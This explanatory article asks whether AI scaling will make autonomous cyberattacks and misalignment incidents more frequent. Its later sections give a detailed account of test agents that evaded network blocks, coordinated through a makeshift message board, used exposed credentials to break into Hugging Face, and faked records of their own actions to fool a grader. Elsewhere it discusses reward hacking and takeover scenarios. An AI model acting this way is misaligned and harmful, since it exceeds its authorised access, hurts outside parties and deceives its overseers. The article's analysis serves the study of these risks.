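# Will continued AI scaling make autonomous cyberattacks and misalignment incidents more frequent?

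## What exactly is being predicted, and what counts as an incident?

The prediction is that as developers keep scaling up AI systems, the systems will more often carry out cyberattacks with little or no human help and act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. It gained a wide audience in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to.

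People who make this prediction do not all mean the same thing by it. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which only partly endorses the worry, reports the AI safety community's view that such incidents are likely to become "much more widespread and damaging as agents become more capable". In CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, expects "a lot more hacks and unauthorized actions" before anyone finds a solution. Her prediction is about the number of incidents, while the safety community's also covers damage and links the increase to agents' growing capability. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

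### Scaling, agents, misalignment and reward hacking

Scaling means increasing the compute, or amount of calculation, that goes into an AI model. Developers can use the extra compute for initial training, for reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well), or for letting the finished model work longer on each problem. California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, counts only training compute. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The number of agents at work can also grow without scaling, for example if a company runs ten times as many copies of last year's model.

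An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, quote the European Union's description of systems that act with limited human interaction "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a database.

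Misalignment is a system's consistent pursuit of something that its developers or users did not intend, as opposed to a random mistake. The International AI Safety Report's definition, quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, also includes goals that conflict with society's intentions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) uses a narrower definition, limited to cases in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. None of these definitions requires malice, and the DeepMind paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that the model learned as a kind of instinct and cases where the model makes no effort to hide what it does.

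Reward hacking, a common form of the problem, occurs when a model gets a high score, in training or in a test, in a way the designers did not intend. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whom CBS News interviewed, calls the general pattern "genie behavior", in which a wish comes true by unexpected and sometimes harmful means. ImpossibleBench measures this pattern with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any passing answer must be a cheat. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one part of the set, and on 9% when it could flag a task for a human. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting.

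### Who chose the target?

In a directed attack, a human orders the intrusion and an AI agent largely carries it out. In an undirected attack, the agent breaks into a system that no human asked it to attack. Accidents caused by incompetent systems belong in neither class. Shah and colleagues make similar distinctions based on who has bad intent: the user (misuse), the AI system (misalignment) or nobody (mistakes). Three short cases show how well these distinctions work in practice.

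If a criminal tells an agent to steal a company's customer records, and the agent finds a weakness, gets in and copies the files, this is a directed attack, even if the criminal does nothing more after giving the order. The model may have followed its user's instructions perfectly, but the developer failed to prevent the misuse. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that somebody else's agent reads, and the agent may then obey them instead of its operator. Any resulting intrusion is also a directed attack, because a human chose the aim.

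Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skill, and the agent enters a third party's server to get the answers, as happened at Hugging Face. No human chose that target, so the attack is undirected. It is also reward hacking, because the agent was after a score. But an attack can be undirected without any misalignment. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that in several of the 2026 cases an outside testing firm had given the models internet access by mistake. An agent that believes it is in a simulation can mistake a real company's website for its practice target. The instructions and logs are usually enough to establish whether an attack was undirected. It is much harder to establish whether the agent was misaligned, because that depends on why it acted as it did.

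In the last case, an agent tidying a disk misreads a folder name and deletes the user's files. Nobody intended harm, and the agent was pursuing the right goal badly. Such accidents should become rarer with scaling, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies. If the user had told the agent to delete nothing, the same deletion would have been an unsanctioned action, one outside the scope that the operator authorised. Bouke applies that test regardless of intent. His audit of 22 published incidents includes the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025, and he codes the agent's route as prohibited. Many people would call that event a blunder, so any count of incidents depends on how such cases are classified.

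### Four tiers of severity

"High-risk incident" covers too wide a range to be useful without grades. Four tiers separate events that call for different responses:

- Tier 1, contained action: the agent does or tries something outside its authorised scope, and nothing changes outside the operator's own systems.
- Tier 2, break-in: the agent enters a computer system that belongs to someone else.
- Tier 3, serious damage: people suffer substantial loss, such as injuries, an outage of critical infrastructure or the destruction of valuable data.
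- Tier 4, catastrophe: a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

An incident belongs to the highest tier whose criteria it meets, so an agent that erases its own operator's records can cause a tier 3 incident without accessing an outsider's server.

Research on agent safety supports distinguishing a contained action from a break-in. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse them, whether they reached another party, and whether they gave someone new access or powers. The threshold for serious damage is less clear, and a forecaster would have to define it by a sum of money or a list of harms.

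Some organizations would not count the lower tiers as incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, defines an incident in *Name it to tame it* by harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Under this definition, a contained action is at most a hazard, and it is debatable whether a break-in that damaged nothing counts. Other definitions include near misses, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, and the standard definition of an attack in information security includes mere attempts. Two registers covering the same year could therefore have very different totals.

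The threshold for catastrophe comes from legislation. California and New York adopted it first, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to theirs. All three laws require that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of several things, two of which matter for the prediction: carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes falls in share value from damage, so a stock-market panic after a hack would not by itself make the hack a catastrophe.

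*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. That is 20,000 times the legal threshold for deaths and 100 times the threshold for losses. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% by the survey's definition should put it higher by the legal definition.

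### Three claims in one

"More frequent" and "worse" can refer to three different claims. The first is that the total rises, meaning more incidents happen in a year, for whatever reason. The second is that the rate rises, meaning any single run of an agent, from when it receives a task until it stops, becomes more likely to produce an incident. The third is that severity rises, with incidents progressing from break-ins to serious damage and then to catastrophe.

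The total number of incidents, the rate per use and the severity of each incident can rise or fall independently. If use grows fast enough, the total rises even when each new model causes fewer incidents per use than the last. The total could also stay flat while break-ins shift from harmless to expensive. The total matters most to someone who runs a hospital network, while a regulator needs the rate to judge whether new models are safer than old ones.

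There is a further trap, because nobody observes the true total. People observe the incidents that somebody noticed and published. For undirected attacks and other unsanctioned actions, four factors produce that number:

recorded incidents = exposure × attempt rate × success rate × disclosure rate

Exposure is the number of agent runs in a period that could reach real systems. The attempt rate is the share of those runs in which the agent tries an unsanctioned action, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that take effect. Multiplying these three factors gives the number of real incidents, regardless of severity. The disclosure rate is the share of real incidents that someone detects and makes public, so multiplying by it gives the number of publicly known incidents. The equation holds by definition if each share is taken from the group counted in the previous step and all four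 factors refer to the same kind of incident.

AI agents can attempt prohibited actions far more often than they complete them. Bouke, who makes a similar distinction for each step of an agent's work, cites an experiment in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another experiment, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Counting only completed actions would have made the second model look fairly safe.

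The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the factors combine for break-ins.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (runs) | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | × 5 |
| Attempt rate | 2 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 | × 0.5 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Real incidents | 2 | 10 | × 5 |
| Disclosure rate | 25% | 50% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 0.5 | 5 | × 10 |

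In the earlier period, agents make 20 attempts, of which two succeed and an average of 0.5 become public. In the later period, they make 50 attempts, of which ten succeed and five become public. Public records have risen tenfold and actual incidents fivefold, even though the agents have become half as likely to make an attempt. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the records that the models' inclinations had become more dangerous.

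How the incident rate per run changed depends on whether an incident means an attempt or a completed break-in. Attempts per run halved, but each attempt became twice as likely to succeed, so completed break-ins stayed at two per million runs.

Longer runs also make the incident rate harder to interpret. In Bouke's model, an agent has some chance at each step of finishing the job properly and some chance of taking an action that has an effect outside its scope. If both chances are 1% per step, a run of at most ten steps ends in such an action 9.2% of the time. With a limit of fifty steps, the same formula gives about 32%. The agent would seem more than three times worse when measured by incidents per run, even though its behaviour at each step is identical.

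Disclosure also takes time. One incident in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian statistics portal, occurred on 18 June 2026. The company detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. A count made at the start of September would have missed it, so the most recent months in any such count show fewer incidents than occurred.

### Is scaling the cause?

Even a proven rise in real incidents would not show what caused it. Scaling could make agents better at getting through barriers, which would raise their success rate, and it could also make them try more or less often. Wider deployment creates more opportunities for incidents, even without a new model. Some training choices, such as rewarding an agent for persisting at tasks it cannot solve honestly, could lead to more attempts at any level of compute.

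AI as Normal Technology says many security practitioners instead blame the 2026 incidents on companies neglecting basic precautions. Bouke's audit gives this view some support. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment let an out-of-scope action take effect, and in 19 an open route to the internet was part of the reason. This support is weaker than it looks because attempts that a barrier stopped mostly go unreported, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how often agents attempt out-of-scope actions.

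The Missing Boundary experiment, described by Bouke, is more informative because its designers independently controlled whether the agent's constraints were weakened and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Loss of control occurred in 55% of runs with both weakened constraints and an opportunity, and in either 9.33% or none of the runs in each of the other three combinations. When the researchers restored the original constraint in a set of high-risk scenarios but left the opportunity in place, the rate fell from 62% to zero. Differences that large, with no change in training compute, could easily obscure an effect of scaling in year-to-year comparisons of incidents.

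The causes also affect one another. More capable agents get more work and wider permissions, so scaling can indirectly increase exposure, and scaling up reinforcement learning is also a choice about training. To isolate the effect of scaling, researchers would have to vary compute while keeping tasks, permissions and barriers fixed, and log both blocked and completed attempts. Bouke examined 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that only 11 kept a scored record that distinguished blocked attempts from completed ones.

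## Why do leading researchers expect more incidents?

The case for expecting more incidents has four premises:

1. Current training methods sometimes produce agents that pursue goals nobody intended.
2. Greater capability makes such an agent more effective and does not remove the goal.
3. Companies are giving agents more access to real systems and letting them run longer without supervision.
4. Safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities.

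According to this argument, incidents will become more frequent and more severe on the present course if all four claims hold. The argument predates the incidents of 2026. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made all four claims in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which first circulated in 2023, when AI systems could do little on their own.

### Goals that nobody chose

Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons why well-meaning developers might build a system that pursues the wrong goal. The reward signal in training usually captures only part of what the developers want, so a system can learn to earn reward without doing what they intended. Training examples also never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one.

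The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, made the same claim in 2026. It released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: an agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so. He said all three came together that summer in a real system. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It is most concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they did.

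Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this reading. They argue that the system worked exactly as its makers built it, because a harmful shortcut is the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and leaves the rules weak. They also object to the panel treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives. In their view, that reasoning only reflects what text is plausible given the training data and the context.

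The objection about motives is serious when judging whether an agent "knowingly" broke a rule, but it does less to weaken the premise about training. An agent that reliably takes harmful shortcuts is pursuing something its developers did not intend, whether or not its reasoning text reveals its motives. Tucker and colleagues' account also implies that the behaviour will recur wherever a company recreates those conditions. The two sides mainly disagree about the remedy. If the cause lies in how companies set up and supervise their agents, better engineering and legal liability could remove much of the problem without any advance in training.

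### More capable agents with the same goal

In the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel attributes ordinary wrong answers to missing knowledge, a misunderstood request or a random mistake, and notes that greater competence often reduces them. Misalignment is harder to fix because when an agent's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's, better planning does not address the fault and "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior".

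A more capable agent can cause an incident where a weaker agent with the same goal would fail. Suppose a company scores agents on whether their programs pass a set of tests, and the agents have learned to pass by any means. A weak agent tries to edit the test file and gives up when it finds the file locked, while a stronger one finds a password that unlocks it.

Greater capability can help misaligned AI systems find loopholes and hide their actions, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that introduces the brief. Better concealment would lower the disclosure rate, so the public record could show fewer incidents even as the real number rose. The panel does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that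 AI systems will stay controllable.

Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that a similarly misaligned group of agents with greater capabilities "could have caused catastrophic damage". Given how fast AI is advancing, he worries that in 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one controller, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

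Amodei supports some steps of this reasoning better than others. He bases his claim about the speed of progress on AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He also cites milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, to show that misalignment is not one company's problem. But Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gives few specifics about how a takeover would happen. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Axios that the internet's mix of networks and technologies makes a single takeover hard to envision. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, added that a traditional botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm needs AI models and computing power. The company that supplies a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computing power.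 Agents that could steal enough of it would escape that limit.

Sabin also notes that, for the test, OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. Amodei's thought experiment therefore starts from agents that were misaligned and also lacked a safeguard. That is realistic for a developer's internal tests, but less so for products sold to the public.

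Some security professionals think an incident far short of a takeover would still do serious harm. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Axios that swarms could do many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. Damage on that scale would be a tier 4 catastrophe.

### More access and less supervision

At a summit session in February 2026, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said that human oversight is reduced because agents can now work for extended periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, also lists the increasing deployment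 and capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's main developments in AI risk.

The 2023 paper argued that organisations would allow this because, as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations that insist on expensive human checking risk losing to competitors that do not. Anthropic's own figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), show how quickly supervision can decrease. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level. By August, that share was 26%.

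Chan and colleagues expect this trend to weaken control because people who do less of the research have fewer opportunities to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems can't readily take over this oversight, because nobody yet knows how to make them oversee other AI systems reliably, and recent generations have become harder to oversee. Without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, or escape containment and act outside their intended environment, as in the paper's Hugging Face example. More capable agents might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form persistent networks that are hard to contain. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, such a loss of control could lead to human extinction, but they present all of this as possible and call the potential impacts uncertain.

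If a misaligned system poisoned its successors, it could pass its unintended goals on to them. Reduced supervision would then make misalignment both more common and harder to catch.

### Can safeguards keep up?

The UN panel says safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. In its view, the Hugging Face incident shows that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which companies can correct with known methods. The panel also raises a more worrying possibility, that today's safeguards will stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them. Fixing every lapse the incident exposed would not solve that problem.

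Safeguards and capabilities are hard to compare because there are rough measures of capability but no agreed measure of safeguards. In its preliminary report in July, the panel said the complexity of tasks that AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. For safeguards, Bengio and colleagues used effort as a stand-in. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. But effort is an imperfect measure, because a small field can make fast progress and a neglected safeguard can still be good enough.

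Much of the worry about the pace of AI progress comes from AI's contribution to AI research. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe whether the effective research workforce would grow fast enough after full automation to outpace the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. Progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from historical data on three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of advances at today's rate would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration.

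The best reason to doubt that safeguards must fall behind is that, according to the same paper, protective measures in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity could also move at the speed of AI. The paper contrasts this with biology, where AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but people must still manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. AI could also accelerate safety research.

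Competition makes it harder for any one developer to wait for its safeguards to catch up. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

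The letter's text makes no prediction about incidents and does not call for an immediate slowdown. The closest thing to a prediction is a comment by one signatory, Dawn Song, who writes that agents can now find and exploit real software flaws and could enable cyberattacks at scale without appropriate safeguards. The signatories disagree even about pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatures therefore show widespread concern inside the companies about speed, but are little evidence of how many incidents the signatories expect.

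Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that AI hacks have not been major so far because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". He said incidents could become major in the next year or couple of years if companies and governments do not do more to secure these systems (*Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*, The Indian Express, 2026).

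### What has changed since 2023

Later events support parts of the argument. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues had only theory or laboratory experiments as evidence for some failures, such as an AI system taking control of the channel that delivers its reward. In 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader that scored their work. AI systems could complete only research tasks that take seconds in 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, and the best now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down for much the same reason. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers had little to study.

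The most serious harms in the 2023 paper, such as large-scale loss of life, remain predictions. According to the paper, some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. Scaling might therefore remove some causes of incidents even if it worsens others.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises do different work. Some of them contain several claims, which support different parts of the conclusion:

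| Claim | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Training sometimes produces unintended goals | A higher total, if use grows |
| Agents get better at defeating barriers | More completed incidents per run, and so a higher total |
| Agents can do more once they are inside a system | Greater severity only |
| More runs can reach real systems | A higher total only |
| Each run lasts longer | A higher rate per run, and so a higher total |
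| Agents receive wider permissions | Mainly greater severity |
| Safeguards fall behind | A higher rate per run and greater severity |

The prediction that the total number of incidents will rise requires the fewest assumptions. If the number of runs in which an incident could occur grew fivefold in a year, the incident rate per run would have to fall by more than 80% for the total to fall. Safeguards could improve a great deal, and even outpace capabilities, without reducing the rate that much. So anyone who accepts that training sometimes goes wrong and that use is growing quickly has good reason to expect more incidents in total.

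Showing that each run is becoming more dangerous requires a stronger argument. Better agents will complete more of the unsanctioned actions they attempt, unless barriers improve as well, but the four premises don't establish that agents will attempt such actions more often. A capable agent might succeed honestly at a task where a weaker one would have cheated. The premise that "safeguards improve more slowly than capability" supports a rising rate of incidents per run only if it means that barriers stop a smaller share of attempts with each new generation of models. Barriers that already stop nearly every attempt could improve slowly without the rate rising.

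Amodei and Hassabis mostly write and speak about how severe incidents could be. Amodei's thought experiment changes how much damage a swarm can do but not how inclined it is to misbehave, so it gives no reason to expect more attempts. Someone could fully accept it and still expect fewer but more dangerous incidents next year.

Two of the premises are also findings about present conditions, which could change. Developers might learn to train agents that rarely pursue unintended goals, and safeguards might begin to catch up. Amodei's proposal depends on this possibility. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. The idea that a better planner pursues a bad goal more effectively is closer to a matter of logic, but experiments would have to show whether the bad goal survives further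 training.

The warnings are also hard to check against what happens, because they only predict what will follow if the present course continues. If companies respond by securing their systems and incidents then become rarer, that will not show that the warnings were wrong.

### Do the speakers gain from the warnings?

Several of the people making this argument run or work for AI companies. A warning that an AI system could take over the internet also advertises the system's power, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that critics dismissed earlier warnings as hype. Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit oneself. His plan would let US companies coordinate on safety standards, possibly with antitrust waivers, which could shield established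 companies from newcomers. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead in AI over autocracies as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and Anthropic would benefit from that lead.

Tucker and colleagues identify a less obvious motive for companies to blame incidents on a model's unintended goals rather than on their own carelessness, the simpler explanation. When a company describes a failure of its testing and oversight as an agent's startling behaviour, some of the blame moves from the company to the model.

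AI companies also have reasons to play down the risks. A company that slows down could lose customers and investors, and publicly describing its own agents' break-ins invites regulation and lawsuits. Some of the people giving these warnings have left the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, Joe Benton, who quit an Anthropic safety team, wrote that safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped in a race to build superintelligence. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

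Researchers with independent opinions may still rely on evidence that is not independent. The panel based its account of the Hugging Face incident partly on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and partly on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When a company controls the logs, its interests can affect which facts outsiders see. That is a reason to ask for more access to the records, but it does not make any premise false. Researchers can test whether agents attempt forbidden actions, and whether barriers stop them, without trusting Amodei or anyone else who stands to gain.

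People's interests also don't reliably predict what they conclude. In Sabin's article, executives at Doppel and Ivanti take the danger of agent swarms seriously, while executives at Expel and iVerify doubt Amodei's version of it. All four companies sell security products or services.

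## What did AI agents do without permission in 2026?

Most public information about undirected attacks in 2026 comes from organisations whose own tests went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the six cases in this table. In all six, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill.

| Case | When (2026) | Who noticed | Disclosed | Safeguards | Internet access | Harm |
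|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Reduced | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Break-in; credentials, private code and data taken |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September | Off | Open by mistake | Break-in; settings changed, personal information read |
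| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Off | Open by mistake | Break-in; user data copied, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Off | Open by mistake | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; break-in at a security company |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Between April and July | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Off | Open by mistake | Break-in at one company |
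| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August | Partly off | Given on purpose | None known; the attempts failed |

### Notes between agents, May to early July

The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began with agents that had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files behind web links. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, an internal store from which agents downloaded software packages.

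Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed. It reasoned that agents working elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

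By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but its agents were already using strangers' credentials at Hugging Face more than six weeks before that attack.

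OpenAI had at least three chances to see what was happening:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
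- On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline. Responders then discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, which agents had in fact done on 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credentials and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is the hardest to explain, because the responders had already found the board and knew which test the agents were taking.

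### The attack of 11–13 July

In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents without direct internet access. It turned off its usual safety filters to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams, and had never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

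These proportions come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside account of the agents' conduct. METR wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Early on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt store online, agents used it to reach the internet again. That night an agent whose task was impossible set up a new message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

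The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents looked for others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but teach the rest of the group something. METR believes the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

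On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. According to OpenAI, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

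About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had already spent several hours on the board. Agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's customers, collected credentials for several of its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in an account at another organisation, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal.

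OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an external process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It linked the break-in to its own agents only after an alert on 19 July about a separate problem, in which agents running on a different internal model had taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Some of the credentials OpenAI had found in its agents' files were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

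This was a break-in (tier 2 on the scale used here). OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes any destruction at Hugging Face. But the agents had enough access to do much more harm.

### What were the agents after?

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks that was not the main motive, and its explanation starts with the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of the tasks by the intended method. In OpenAI's own testing, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

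Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a general way to fool it. That search led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

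Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to get past a scorer that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates, added one of the seven agreed questions, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says it knows of no important redaction that the text fails to mention. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

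Even so, METR's explanation of the motive is more convincing than OpenAI's, because it accounts for why the agents continued for days once they could produce every flag. Agents that only wanted answers had no reason to do so. The motive also matters for prevention, since keeping solutions off the internet would hinder an agent that wants to copy them but would do little about one that is trying to deceive its grader.

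METR found direct evidence of attempted deception. At least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. All the fake entries METR found were small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people.

In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought they were cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings are consistent with Carreira's remark but not with Fortune's suggestion. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, reasoning that the results would be useful to the group, and they were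 generally inclined to help their peers.

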